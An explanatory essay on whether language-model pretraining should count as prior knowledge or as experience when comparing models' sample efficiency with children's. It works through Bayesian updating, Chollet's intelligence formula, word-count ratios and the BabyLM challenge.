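# Whether language-model pretraining counts as prior knowledge or as experience

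## The question and the ideas it needs

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It learns to do this mainly in pretraining, the first and longest phase of its training, when its developers train it on an enormous body of text. People who compare these models with human learners disagree about whether to treat that text as experience, like the speech a child hears, or as something closer to an inheritance, like the brain a child is born with. If it is experience, language models need an extraordinary amount of it and look like poor learners. If it is closer to an inheritance, only what a model learns from after pretraining should count as experience, and the models look like much better learners.

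The gap behind the argument is very large. A child becomes fluent after tens of millions of words, while developers train a modern model on tens of trillions, as Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, put it. That is a factor of about a million. For one recent model the Chinese company DeepSeek gives an exact figure, 33 trillion tokens, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). (A token is the unit of text a model works with, usually a word or part of a word. The difference between words and tokens hardly matters next to a factor of a million.)

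Yet a model trained this way can learn new things quickly. Knoche (2026), in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, points out that a leading model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example, or use a new programming interface correctly after reading its documentation once. So the same system can look as if it needs a million times as much language as a child, or only one example.

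### How pretraining works, and what happens afterwards

Developers start with a neural network, a fixed arrangement of arithmetic operations containing billions of adjustable numbers. These numbers are called weights, and Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* describes them as "numerical dials". At first the weights are random, and so is the text the network produces.

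Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The cat sat on the mat". After the first five words, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The true next token is "mat", and the network incurs a penalty that depends on the probability it assigned to that token. If the probability was 1/4, the penalty is $-\log_2(1/4) = 2$ bits; if it was 1/2, the penalty is 1 bit. An algorithm then works out which direction of change in each weight would have reduced the penalty, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. Training repeats this process over trillions of tokens. Nobody supplies rules of grammar or a list of facts, but information that lowers the penalty, such as the capital of Peru, leaves some trace in the weights.

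*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes their full training sequence, every stage of which changes the weights. Pretraining gives the models most of their knowledge and general language ability and uses most of the computation. The largest model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then trained on the same prediction task with about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. Next, the developers had copies of the model practise tasks such as search and tool use. A checking program scored the outcomes, and the training algorithm adjusted the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The last stage used demonstrations of good behaviour.

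When people use the model, its weights normally stay fixed, but the context varies. The context is the text available to the model in one session, including instructions, documents and examples. In-context learning means getting better at a task from material in the context, with the weights unchanged. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described an early case in an interview that Patel published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Given a list of house prices and floor areas, the model continued the pattern, in effect fitting a line to numbers it had not seen before, though Amodei added that it did not do this very well. In such a case, the network's intermediate results change as it processes the context.

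In-context learning, though, typically emerges only after a model has trained on far more data than any child receives, according to Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*. Because this quick learning is a product of slow pretraining, it is hard to judge either alone.

### Sample efficiency and the starting line

Sample efficiency is how much skill a learner gains per unit of data. Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, offers it as one definition of intelligence: how much someone needs to see in a given field before they can work in it fluently and competently. (The AI researcher François Chollet has a more elaborate definition, with separate terms for what the learner started with and what it went through.)

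"How much someone needs to see" depends on when the counting starts. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, but has also spent some 16 years watching things move, and Patel is willing to add those years to the total. Knoche goes further and describes the new driver as having had a pretraining run of roughly two decades, with a little driving practice on top. Sixteen years is something like 80,000 waking hours, so including them lowers the same teenager's sample efficiency by a factor of about 4,000.

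A learner's prior is what it brings to a task before the first counted observation, and its experience is the information it receives once counting starts. There is a mathematical reason that both definitions have to mention the count.

Suppose a bag holds ten coins: nine are fair, and one is a trick coin that lands heads 80% of the time. A player draws a coin at random. The player's belief that it is the trick coin starts at 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule is the recipe for revising this belief as the coin is flipped:

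$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{flips} \mid \text{trick coin})}{P(\text{flips} \mid \text{fair coin})}$$

A head has probability 0.8 with the trick coin and 0.5 with a fair one, so each head multiplies the odds that the coin is the trick one by 1.6. Suppose the coin comes up heads five times and then, after a break, five more times. The first batch multiplies the odds by $1.6^5$, about 10.5, which raises the probability of the trick coin from 0.100 to 0.538. The second batch multiplies the odds by 10.5 again and raises the probability to 0.924. (These values are from a worked table in *Sequential Bayesian Updating*, an online teaching text.) Treating the ten flips as one batch multiplies the original odds by $1.6^{10}$, about 110, and also gives 0.924.

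Reaching 0.924 took ten flips if the count starts when the player draws the coin, or five if it starts after the break. Both counts are correct, and the rule works the same way with either.

Another player, whose bag held seven trick coins and six fair ones, would start at 7/13, or 0.538, before seeing a single flip. The first player needed five flips to reach that number, but from then on the two will agree (up to rounding) about everything. Someone who saw only the number 0.538 couldn't tell whether it came from a better starting bag or from the flips.

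Statisticians call the belief before seeing the data the prior and the belief afterward the posterior. Lindley (2000), in *The philosophy of statistics*, regretted both names because they are relative terms: "Today's posterior is tomorrow's prior." Lindley preferred a notation that shows what each belief rests on. If $\theta$ is the unknown quantity, $K$ the knowledge someone already has and $x$ the new data, then the belief goes from $p(\theta \mid K)$ to $p(\theta \mid x, K)$. In this notation, the dispute about pretraining is over whether the trillions of pretraining tokens belong in $x$ or in $K$. Bayes' rule can be applied either way. Lindley also doubted that anyone is ever truly ignorant about a real quantity. If that is right, there is no natural starting point of zero knowledge, and someone has to choose where to start.

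In-context learning fits the same scheme. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich describe the ideal predictor of a text as starting with a prior over possible languages and revising it with each token of the context. Training stores an approximation of that predictor in the weights, and the context then supplies the data.

A real network is only roughly like the player with the coins. The order of the flips doesn't affect the player's final belief, but developers clearly think order matters in training, since the *K2-Horizon* team kept its more carefully chosen text for later. The point about the starting line still holds, because it doesn't depend on exact Bayesian arithmetic. Each stage of training starts from the weights the previous stage ended with, however the network reached them.

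The starting point also has to be chosen separately for the person and the model. Suppose an adult and a trained model each read a 500-word page that explains a new notation, and both then use it correctly. Counting from the page, each needed 500 words. Counting from birth, the adult needed about 200 million words (Patel's estimate of what a person hears and sees by adulthood). Counting from random weights, DeepSeek's model needed 33 trillion tokens, around 165,000 times as many. If the adult is counted from the page and the model from random weights, the model needed 66 billion times as many as the adult. If the adult is counted from birth and the model from the page, the adult needed 400,000 times as many as the model.

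### What an adult and a model have each drawn on

An adult's abilities come from at least three sources. Genes supply the plan of a brain which, as Amodei noted in the interview with Patel, starts out with regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs. Culture supplies what earlier generations worked out, such as number words, writing and algebra. The person's own life supplies everything they have seen, heard, read and tried. Culture is hard to separate from this third source because it reaches people only through their own lives. A count of the words they have heard or read therefore already includes culture, but not the work earlier generations did to develop it. A student can learn algebra from one textbook without repeating the centuries of effort that went into it.

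The corresponding list for a model begins with its architecture, the arrangement of operations its designers chose before training. The architecture gives the model little to start with. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich describe it as a set of general biases toward smoothness and toward building wholes out of parts, with no information about which languages are possible. Next come pretraining, later training that improves particular skills, and finally the context of a single session.

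The two lists don't match exactly. Much pretraining text records human culture, which a person encounters during life. But pretraining also sets the state from which all the model's later learning starts, as genes do for a person, at least at birth. In their simplest forms, the three common classifications all count architecture as prior knowledge and later training and context as experience, but they differ on where to put pretraining.

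If pretraining counts as experience, its tokens are data the model learned from, and a fair measure of the model's sample efficiency includes all of them. People who count this way tend to conclude that models know a great deal but learn inefficiently. Patel, for example, estimates that people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than models.

If pretraining counts as prior knowledge, only the data that comes afterwards counts as experience. People who take this view tend to conclude that a pretrained model learns some new things from about as little data as a person needs. Knoche comes close to this view, attributing many of the most extreme ratios between model and human data use to comparisons of experienced humans with networks that start from scratch.

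On the mixed reading, pretraining does some of what evolution does and some of what learning within a lifetime does, so only a share of the tokens counts as experience. The answer depends on the size of that share, which nobody has measured. In his interview with Patel, Amodei places pretraining somewhere between the two processes. He thinks the gap in sample efficiency is real but guesses that it probably doesn't matter.

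## Chollet's formula and the three places a language model can fit in it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a learner acquires new skills. His formula has one term for what the learner knows at the start and another for the information it receives afterwards, but none for pretraining. Anyone who uses it to score a language model must first decide where pretraining goes, and the score depends heavily on that decision.

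### Buying skill

Chollet objected to how AI researchers measured progress. A company would pick a game, train a program until it beat the best human players, and present the victory as a step toward general intelligence. He argued that developers can get a program to almost any level of skill at a known task without making it able to handle anything new.

One way to give a program skill at a task is to write the knowledge in by hand. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was useless for anything except chess and similar board games, and building it taught researchers little about human thinking. The other way is to add training data. Chollet's extreme case is a lookup table that stores many game situations, each with a good move, and handles a new situation by selecting the move for the most similar stored one. The table hardly generalizes, but a video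 game can generate unlimited training data, and with enough of it every new situation is close to one in the table, so the table plays well. OpenAI Five beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found strategies that reliably beat it.

Chollet wants to judge a system's skill relative to what went into producing it, because we can't infer a machine's intelligence from its skill alone. Skill is decent evidence of intelligence in people, since nobody is born knowing chess and a strong player must have learned it.

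In this discussion, Chollet mentions pretraining only in passing. He writes that when researchers test a program on a fixed set of known tasks, its developers can have it practise those tasks, build in knowledge about them, or use outside knowledge from pretraining. Practice is experience and built-in knowledge is a prior, but he lists pretraining separately and doesn't say which of the two it resembles.

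### What the formula measures

In Chollet's setup, an intelligent system goes through a training phase on a task. It meets situations, responds, gets feedback and updates itself, a sequence he calls the curriculum. At the end of training, it outputs a skill program, a frozen version of its ability at that task. Only the skill program runs in the evaluation phase.

Chollet measures information using algorithmic complexity. The complexity $H(s)$ of a string $s$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. $H(a \mid b)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $a$ when given $b$ as input, not counting the length of $b$. It is close to zero if $b$ contains everything needed to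 construct $a$.

Let $Sol$ be the shortest skill program that reaches the required level of skill at a task, and let $IS_0$ be the intelligent system as it stands before training. The system's priors for that task are

$$P = \frac{H(Sol) - H(Sol \mid IS_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

$P$ is the share of the solution that the system already holds, so it cannot exceed 1. Only relevant information counts, so knowledge of French history adds nothing to $P$ for chess.

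Experience builds up step by step. If $IS_t$ is the system at step $t$ and $data_t$ is the situation, response and feedback at that step, then

$$E = \frac{1}{H(Sol)} \sum_t \big[ H(Sol \mid IS_t) - H(Sol \mid IS_t, data_t) \big]$$

The expression in brackets is the amount by which the missing part of the solution would shrink if the system took in everything useful in the data at that step. If the system takes in less, the information it missed still counts as new the next time it appears and goes into the sum again. In Chollet's example of a 100-step curriculum, a fast learner gets all it needs from the first ten steps, so the remaining 90 add nothing to its experience. All 100 steps count for a slow learner that needs every one.

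$P$ measures the information a system holds, while $E$ measures the information it has been exposed to. $P$ cannot exceed 1, but $E$ has no upper limit because a slow enough learner can encounter the same missing bits any number of times.

The last quantity is generalization difficulty, or $GD$. Let $TrainSol$ be the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training situations. Then

$$GD = \frac{H(Sol \mid TrainSol, IS_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

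Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution still to be found given the starting system and the shortest program that fits the training data. In Chollet's example, a learner sees two labeled points on a line, −0.75 ("false") and 0.15 ("true"). The shortest rule that fits them is roughly "true if the number is above zero". The next point is −0.1 and its label is "true", so the rule fails. A longer program that remembers both old points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Generalization difficulty is high when the shortest rule for past data needs a lot of editing to work on future data. Chollet calls this version developer-aware because the starting system, $IS_0$, includes whatever the developers built in. Something the developers anticipated is not new to the system in his sense.

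The core of the definition is the ratio

$$\frac{GD}{P + E}$$

and the full formula wraps some weights around it:

$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} \Pr(C) \, \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

Here $T$ is a task, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ is the value someone places on solving it. $\Pr(C)$ is the probability that the system goes through curriculum $C$, and the sum is over the curricula that get it to skill level $\theta_T$. The average is over every task in a chosen scope, such as the tasks that matter to people.

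### A learner that keeps one percent

The following example applies Chollet's definitions to invented numbers. Chollet gives neither the example nor the conclusion about pretraining that follows from it.

Suppose the shortest solution to a task takes 100 bits. Ordinary text repeatedly contains 80 of them, such as vocabulary, arithmetic and the usual layout of a set of instructions. The other 20 are specific to the task and appear only in the prompt. The learner starts with none of the 100 bits. Each time it encounters the 80 bits in text, it learns 1% of those it still lacks.

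On the first pass the text offers 80 missing bits and the learner keeps 0.8. On the second pass the text offers 79.2 and the learner keeps 0.792, and so on. The total on offer is

$$80 + 79.2 + 78.408 + \dots = \frac{80}{0.01} = 8{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

After 1,000 passes, the learner is missing less than 0.01 bits of the 80. The prompt then supplies the last 20 bits, which the learner takes in at once.

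Under the experience reading, pretraining text counts as data the learner has used, so the learner starts with $P = 0$ and has 8,020 bits of experience, which gives $E = 80.2$. Under the prior reading, pretraining counts as part of what the learner starts with, so we measure from the end of pretraining. The learner then already holds 80 of the 100 bits, so $P = 0.8$, and the prompt adds $E = 0.2$.

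| Share absorbed per pass | Where pretraining goes | P | E | P + E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Experience | 0 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| 1% | Prior | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 10% | Experience | 0 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 10% | Prior | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 100% | Experience | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100% | Prior | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

For the 1% learner, moving pretraining from $E$ to $P$ removes 7,920 bits from the total, which are exactly the bits in the text that the learner failed to keep. A perfect learner keeps every bit, so its total is the same under both readings. On Chollet's definitions, the two readings therefore differ only in whether they count information that the learner saw but did not keep.

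Counting pretraining as a prior also gives the slow learner the lowest possible total, $P + E$. A system that ends up with the whole solution must have got all of it either at the start or during training, so $P + E$ cannot fall much below 1. The total then no longer distinguishes a model that needed a thousand passes from one that needed a single pass.

A token count should not be substituted for $E$, though, because $E$ excludes irrelevant information and repetitions of what the model has already learned. For any given task, most of the 33 trillion tokens behind DeepSeek's model are irrelevant. A model that reads a million times as much text as a child has therefore not necessarily had a million times the child's experience in Chollet's sense. The important figure is the share of relevant information that a model absorbs at each exposure, and the 1% here is only an illustration.

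### Why a better denominator may not give a better score

Counting pretraining as experience also changes the numerator. $IS_0$ is then an untrained network. Suppose the shortest program that fits all the training situations leaves 40 of the 100 bits still to find. Then $GD$ is 0.4 and the ratio is 0.4/80.2, or about 0.005.

Under the prior reading, $IS_0$ is the trained model, which already holds 80 bits. At most 20 can be missing, so $GD$ cannot be above 0.2. If 10 bits are still missing given the shortest program that fits the examples in the prompt, $GD$ and the ratio are both 0.1. That ratio is about 20 times the one under the experience reading, whereas the change in the denominator alone would have made it 80 times as large. If only half a bit is missing, the ratio is 0.005, about the same as under the experience reading. If nothing is missing, the score is zero, however little data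 the model used after pretraining.

Chollet intended something like this. He notes that a task has very low generalization difficulty for a system that starts out able to perform it well, so the system scores poorly. Calling pretraining a prior is therefore not enough to raise a language model's score. The model must also succeed at tasks whose solutions are not already mostly in its weights, and those tasks are hard to identify when the training text runs to trillions of tokens.

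### Objections to the definition

Nobody can compute these quantities for a real model, because algorithmic complexity is uncomputable. In *On a measure of intelligence*, Gurevich (2024) points out that no computable function can even approximate it to within a fixed error. Gurevich accepts that efficiency in acquiring skills is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it captures the whole intuitive notion. Gurevich also finds Chollet's formalization unconvincing and notes that Chollet proves no theorems with it. On this view, the mathematics can only inspire a measure of intelligence.

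Gurevich's more specific objection is that $GD$ depends on the programming language used to measure the length of the shortest program. Switching languages changes that length by no more than a constant, which theorists usually ignore, but the constant can be large enough to change a ratio such as $GD$ greatly. If 1 bit of a 100-bit solution is missing, $GD$ is 0.01, which means almost no generalization difficulty. In a language where every shortest program is a million bits longer, $GD$ for the same task is 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost the maximum of 1.

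In the worked example, that change of language would do uneven damage. The numerators of $P$ and $E$ are differences between complexities, so the extra million bits cancel there and remain only in $H(Sol)$ underneath. Both totals shrink by the same factor, and the experience total is still 80.2 times the prior total. $GD$ has no such cancellation. It rises to nearly 1 under both readings, and the offset from the numerator disappears. The point about wasted exposure therefore survives this particular objection, while the size of the offset does not. (A more perverse language, with a one-word command that prints the solution, would make $H(Sol)$ tiny and all three quantities meaningless.)

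Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects to equating intelligence with learning efficiency. Many studies find that children learn better than adults, so the definition implies that people become less intelligent as they grow up. This is a problem for Chollet, and a bigger one if the count restarts at each age, because what an adult already knows then raises $P$ and lowers $GD$. Chen also imagines one student who learns quickly up to 90% mastery and then slows down, and another who starts slowly but learns faster beyond that point. Chollet would answer by comparing learners at a fixed level of skill, which gives a definite winner, though the winner can depend on the level chosen.

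Some of Chen's other criticisms are mistaken. Chen describes Chollet as assuming unlimited data, but the formula exists largely to penalise systems that rely on it. Chen also says the definition would rank AI far above people because a machine can memorize hundreds of thousands of data points in a short time, but the formula counts the amount of information, not the time taken to absorb it.

According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of artificial general intelligence, Chollet's approach is hard to satisfy by adding training data because it compares data efficiency and not peak performance. That is clearly true if the data count as experience. If they count as a prior, a developer can add any amount and $P$ will never pass 1, so only the numerator can prevent the developer from satisfying the definition this way.

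### Three places for the model

The first place a language model can fit in Chollet's formula is at the output end. His own example of an intelligent system is an algorithm that builds and trains neural networks to play games, and his example of a skill program is the finished network for one game. If text replaces games, the training algorithm is the intelligent system, pretraining is its curriculum, and the frozen model is a skill program, so pretraining counts as experience. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) also treats training data as experience. It compares the data used to train image recognition and Go systems to decades or even centuries of human experience, and concludes that these systems are relatively unintelligent by human standards.

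A frozen model that learns from its context can still count as a skill program, because Chollet allows a skill program to have working memory and to adapt to new situations within its task. In-context learning can then be one more skill that training produced. Strictly, the prompt would belong to the evaluation phase, so $E$ in the worked example would be 80 rather than 80.2.

This placement is a problem because developers run pretraining once and people then use the model for thousands of tasks. Chollet assumes, for simplicity, that a system begins each new task in a blank state with only its built-in priors, so the text that taught the model English counts again in full for every task that involves English. Under the same assumption, a person would have to relearn English before each exam. Chollet says that the definitions extend readily to lifelong learning, but he doesn't write the extension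 out. One natural extension lets $IS_0$ for each task include whatever the system kept from earlier tasks. Pretraining would then count as experience for the first task and as a prior for every later one.

The trained model itself can then be the intelligent system, with the context as its curriculum. Chollet's other example of an intelligent system is a program that takes a puzzle and writes a second program to solve it. A language model that reads a few worked examples and writes some Python closely fits this description. On this reading, the weights are part of $IS_0$, so pretraining counts as prior knowledge. The definitions on the *ARC-AGI Series* page from ARC Prize, the organization that runs Chollet's benchmark, also favor this reading. They describe prior knowledge as what an entity brings to a task before being introduced to it. For any task that a model first encounters in a prompt,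 that includes everything learned in pretraining.

But counting pretraining as a prior creates a problem under Chollet's rules for fair comparison. The formula can in principle compare systems with different priors, since $P$ and $E$ are in the same units. But he says nobody can fully quantify prior knowledge in practice, so researchers should compare only systems whose priors are similar. His proposed test assumes the knowledge that people seem to be born with, about objects, agents, small numbers and space, and he says researchers should not use it on AI systems with more extensive priors. A model pretrained on trillions of tokens has more extensive priors than a newborn. Calling pretraining a prior therefore makes the denominator more favorable to the model but also disqualifies the model from the comparison. A comparison with an educated adult is easier to defend, because the adult has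 also acquired a great deal of knowledge, but someone would still need to show that the model's knowledge and the adult's are similar.

The remaining option is to treat pretraining as part of intelligence. Chollet distinguishes knowledge priors, which are about how the world is (for example, that objects persist when out of sight), from meta-learning priors, which are about how to learn (for example, the assumption that information comes in modules that fit into a hierarchy). He wants a fair test to control for knowledge priors but not for meta-learning priors, because he considers those to be the intelligence the test is meant to measure. If pretraining mostly teaches a network how to learn from text, then it is how the network became intelligent, and it belongs in neither $P$ nor $E$.

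In the worked example, suppose that 50 of the 80 bits from pretraining are about how to learn and 30 are facts. Removing the 50 from $P$ leaves 0.3, and $P + E$ drops from 1.0 to 0.5. If all 80 are about how to learn, it drops to 0.2, about 400 times lower than the 80.2 of the experience reading. (This follows Chollet's prose. His equation for $P$ makes no such exception, because $IS_0$ includes the system's learning rules along with everything else. $GD$ would also still depend on the whole starting system.)

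So a lot depends on how the bits are sorted into meta-learning priors and knowledge priors, and Chollet concedes in a footnote that the line between them is "subjective since knowledge facilitates skill acquisition". His example is the neural machinery people use to find their way around in two dimensions, which could be described as knowledge about space or as a specialized way of learning about places. Much of what a model gets from text also fits both descriptions. Knowing how grammar books are laid out is knowledge about grammar books, and it is also a large part of knowing how to learn a language from one.

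*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* gives a sporting example of the same difficulty. Someone who has learned tennis picks up badminton faster, and then picks up squash faster still. The hours on the tennis court were experience when the task was tennis. By the time the player takes up squash, those hours have become partly knowledge about rackets and partly a better way of learning racket sports. The same ambiguity makes a pretrained model's success hard to interpret. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023) avoids such models partly because, if ChatGPT learned a language well, nobody could tell whether it had good inductive biases or had already encountered the language.

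### What Chollet has said about pretraining since

In a 2024 interview that Patel published as *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Chollet came close to treating the language model as a skill program. He said that a model in ordinary use is frozen and does not learn as it runs. Making it bigger and training it on more data adds skill and usefulness, he said, but it is "not increasing the intelligence of the system one bit".

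Patel replied that models become able to generalize efficiently as developers pretrain larger ones, and gave the example of a Google model that could translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers after reading a grammar and dictionary in its context. Chollet assumed that the model had found a suitable template in its training data. If Patel were right, he said, language models would do well on ARC, his benchmark of simple visual puzzles, and at the time they did badly. That evidence no longer holds. In *ARC Prize 2025* (January 2026), Chollet, Knoop and colleagues judged that the remaining obstacles to reaching the target accuracy on the first two versions of the benchmark were mainly engineering ones. They also said that reasoning systems, which work through a problem in writing before answering, had some fluid intelligence, the ability to handle new problems.

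In the interview, Patel asked why bigger models are more sample-efficient, and Chollet answered that they have more reusable building blocks for picking up new patterns. This is close to saying that pretraining supplies a prior about how to learn, although he limited the claim to patterns that resemble what the model already knows.

Chollet later said he would be impressed by a language model that solved 80% of ARC after training only on material related to core knowledge. When Patel began to object that children come with what is in their genes, Chollet rephrased, saying he would accept any training data that did not explicitly try to anticipate the test. The original condition would rule out almost all pretraining, while the revised one allows general text from the internet and excludes only artificial puzzles that developers make to resemble the test. The revision shifts the objection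 from how much a model has read to whether someone prepared it for the task, or from $E$ to $GD$ in the formula.

In the 2026 report, Chollet and colleagues write that AI systems can now reliably automate a kind of task if the pretraining text covers the relevant knowledge well enough and there is a way to check the answers. They say that current models' reasoning ability depends on their knowledge in a way that human reasoning does not, and that the field needs methods to separate reasoning from knowledge. In the formula's terms, the models do best where $P$ is high and $GD$ is low.

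The contrast with people is the weaker part of this argument. Patel pointed out in 2024 that teaching a baby the axioms of set theory doesn't produce a mathematician, and that children practice algebra for years before they can reason with it. Chollet agreed that reasoning requires memory, and that most of what people learn in school is memorization. When Patel suggested that human insight might also be a matter of finding the right circuit in the brain, Chollet said it was "a matter of degree".

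## A child's words and a model's tokens

Nobody can compute Chollet's measure of experience, so people who compare children with language models usually count words instead. A word count is cruder, but it lets researchers train a model on no more words than a child hears and test what it learns.

### Counting what a child hears

In 1995, the American psychologists Betty Hart and Todd Risley published the best-known count of the words young children hear. Observers recorded the talk around a young child in each of 42 families for about an hour a month, and Hart and Risley scaled the hourly totals up to whole days. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, take a figure of around 30,000 words a day, or about 11 million a year, from this work. Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic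 Generalization?*, takes a figure of around 3 million a year, or some 8,000 a day, from the same work. The higher figure fits the professional families in the sample, and the lower one fits the poorest.

Later researchers replaced the visiting observer with a recorder that the child wears all day, and used software to estimate how many words it picks up. *Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) relies on a study of this kind that put the total at 2 to 7 million words a year, including speech the child only overhears. Even the top of that range is well below 11 million. One likely reason is that parents talk more than usual during an hour when an observer is recording them.

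The number of words children hear also varies widely between homes and cultures. Linzen mentions an MIT professor's child who heard or produced about 8 million words between the ages of 9 and 24 months, or roughly 17,500 a day. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, adults spend about one-fifteenth as much time per hour speaking to their children as highly educated American families do. Tsimane children still learn their language. They may need very few words to do so, or they may learn a lot from talk between other people, in which case counting only speech addressed to children underestimates their input.

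### From three orders of magnitude to six

Meta pretrained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens of text. A person who heard 30,000 words a day would need about 1.4 million years to hear that many words. Matching the 33 trillion tokens of DeepSeek's 2026 model would take 3 million years.

Published ratios vary much more than the word counts do. The table divides the pretraining text of five models by four plausible human totals. A five-year-old has heard 10 million words at the low end of the day-long recordings, or roughly 50 million at 30,000 words a day. Based on the same recordings, 100 million is an upper limit for a 13-year-old. Patel estimates 200 million for an adult.

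| Model and size of pretraining text | 10 million words | 50 million | 100 million | 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (2018), 3.3 billion words | 330 | 66 | 33 | 17 |
| T5 (2019), 130 billion words | 13,000 | 2,600 | 1,300 | 650 |
| Llama 2 (2023), 2 trillion tokens | 200,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Llama 3 (2024), 15 trillion tokens | 1,500,000 | 300,000 | 150,000 | 75,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026), 33 trillion tokens | 3,300,000 | 660,000 | 330,000 | 165,000 |

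The ratio varies by a factor of 10,000 depending on the model, but by a factor of 20 at most depending on the human total. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, put it at three or four orders of magnitude and Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich put it at six, mostly because they are thinking of different models.

Other choices affect the model-to-human ratio less. English text has about four tokens for every three words, so converting tokens to words lowers the ratio by a quarter. Reading for an hour a day at 240 words a minute adds about 5 million words a year to the human total, about half of what a child hears in a year at 30,000 words a day.

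The largest ratios have a more serious problem, which is that they compare roughly the number of words a child needed to become fluent with however many tokens a model's developers chose to use. Developers continue training long after the model writes good English, because more text also teaches it chemistry and programming. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, wrote fairly fluent paragraphs after training on about 8 billion tokens. That is 80 times the 13-year-old's total, which is still a large ratio but far below a million.

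### Linzen's case for counting pretraining

Linzen was writing about leaderboards, the public rankings that researchers use to compare models. At the time, developers usually pretrained a network on as much text as they liked, trained it further on examples of a particular task, and then tested it on other examples from the same collection. The leaderboard recorded only the final score.

T5, a Google model, led one of these rankings in 2020 with 88.9%, just behind untrained human annotators at 89.8% and more than 20 points ahead of BERT's score a few months earlier. Linzen points out that T5 and BERT had similar designs and training objectives and differed mainly in scale. T5 was trained on about 40 times as much text. Such a ranking doesn't separate the quality of a design from the amount of text and computing power used in training. A network that learned unusually well from a few dozen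 million words would have ranked far below T5, and researchers would have had little reason to study it further.

Linzen proposed additional leaderboards on which every model would get the same pretraining text, with some limited to less than 100 million words. Researchers would train and test models separately in several languages, since a design can be efficient for English alone. They would also stop training models on examples from the test's own collection. (Linzen notes that human annotators get no such preparation, while the models see hundreds of thousands of examples, and suggests that it would be entertaining, if cruel, to give people the same number.)

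This is a good argument if the aim is to build a machine that learns language as people do, which is Linzen's stated aim. Linzen also accepts that an engineer choosing a finished model has no reason to care what text it was trained on. The proposal is less suited to deciding whether people or networks are better learners. Linzen attributes people's quick learning partly to innate building blocks, and the leaderboard would count all of a network's training text but not those building blocks.

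### What a word count leaves out

Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch, which adds up to an enormous amount of raw data. If the eyes send the brain a million bytes a second, a child who is awake for 12 hours a day will have received about 63 trillion bytes through them by the age of four. That is close to the size of Llama 3's training data, whose 15 trillion tokens come to 60 trillion bytes at about four bytes each.

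The writer Gwern rejects this argument in the essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. Gwern calls the raw rate of sensory input meaningless because most of the input is redundant and predictable, as it is for someone sitting in a room looking at a screen. Estimates of the useful content of an image or a sound are usually a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, and quite small models learn to handle both. Gwern also argues that people who are deaf or blind may do worse on language tasks but often reason normally about new problems, which would be impossible if intelligence depended on the volume of sensory data.

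It is reasonable to discount the child's 63 trillion bytes for repetition, but a fair comparison would also discount web text, which is highly repetitive too. No one has estimated how much useful information is left in 15 trillion tokens. The child's sensory input also still counts for something after the discount. A child who hears "ball" while looking at a ball gets information that a text model has to piece together from many sentences. Linzen doubted that any plausible amount of such input could make up for the difference between a person's 50 million words and T5's 130 billion, and wanted researchers to settle the matter by experiment. That doubt may be too strong for learning what words mean, but it is more convincing for grammar, because looking at a ball does little to show where the verb goes in a question.

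Differences in breadth could close the gap only if almost all of a model's text were irrelevant to what a child knows. The objection is that a model learns many languages and fields, while a child learns one or two languages and little law or organic chemistry, so most of the model's text should be left out of the comparison, as it would be in Chollet's formula. But if 1% of Llama 3's text were relevant to what a 13-year-old knows, the model would still have used 150 billion relevant tokens, or 1,500 times the child's total. The totals would be equal only if one token in 150,000 were relevant. Breadth also can't explain how much text smaller models use. BERT's developers trained it on books and the English Wikipedia, which together had 33 times as many words as a 13-year-old has heard.

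Children also ask questions, get answers, and choose what to look at. In theory, a learner that picks its own data can need exponentially less of it. Gwern finds little sign that children choose well, since they will watch the same video hundreds of times and seem to explore a new game largely at random. The repeated viewing is weak evidence, because a child may notice something different each time. But nobody has shown that children choose well enough to account for a factor of thousands in data.

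### BabyLM: giving models a child's share of words

Something close to Linzen's smaller leaderboards now exists. In 2023 Warstadt, Linzen and others started the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train the best language model on a fixed number of words. The Strict track allows 100 million words, which the organizers calculated by multiplying the 2 million to 7 million words a child hears each year by 12 years and rounding up. The Strict-Small track allows 10 million, about what a child hears in the first two to five years. The networks start from random weights, so all the text they train on counts as experience.

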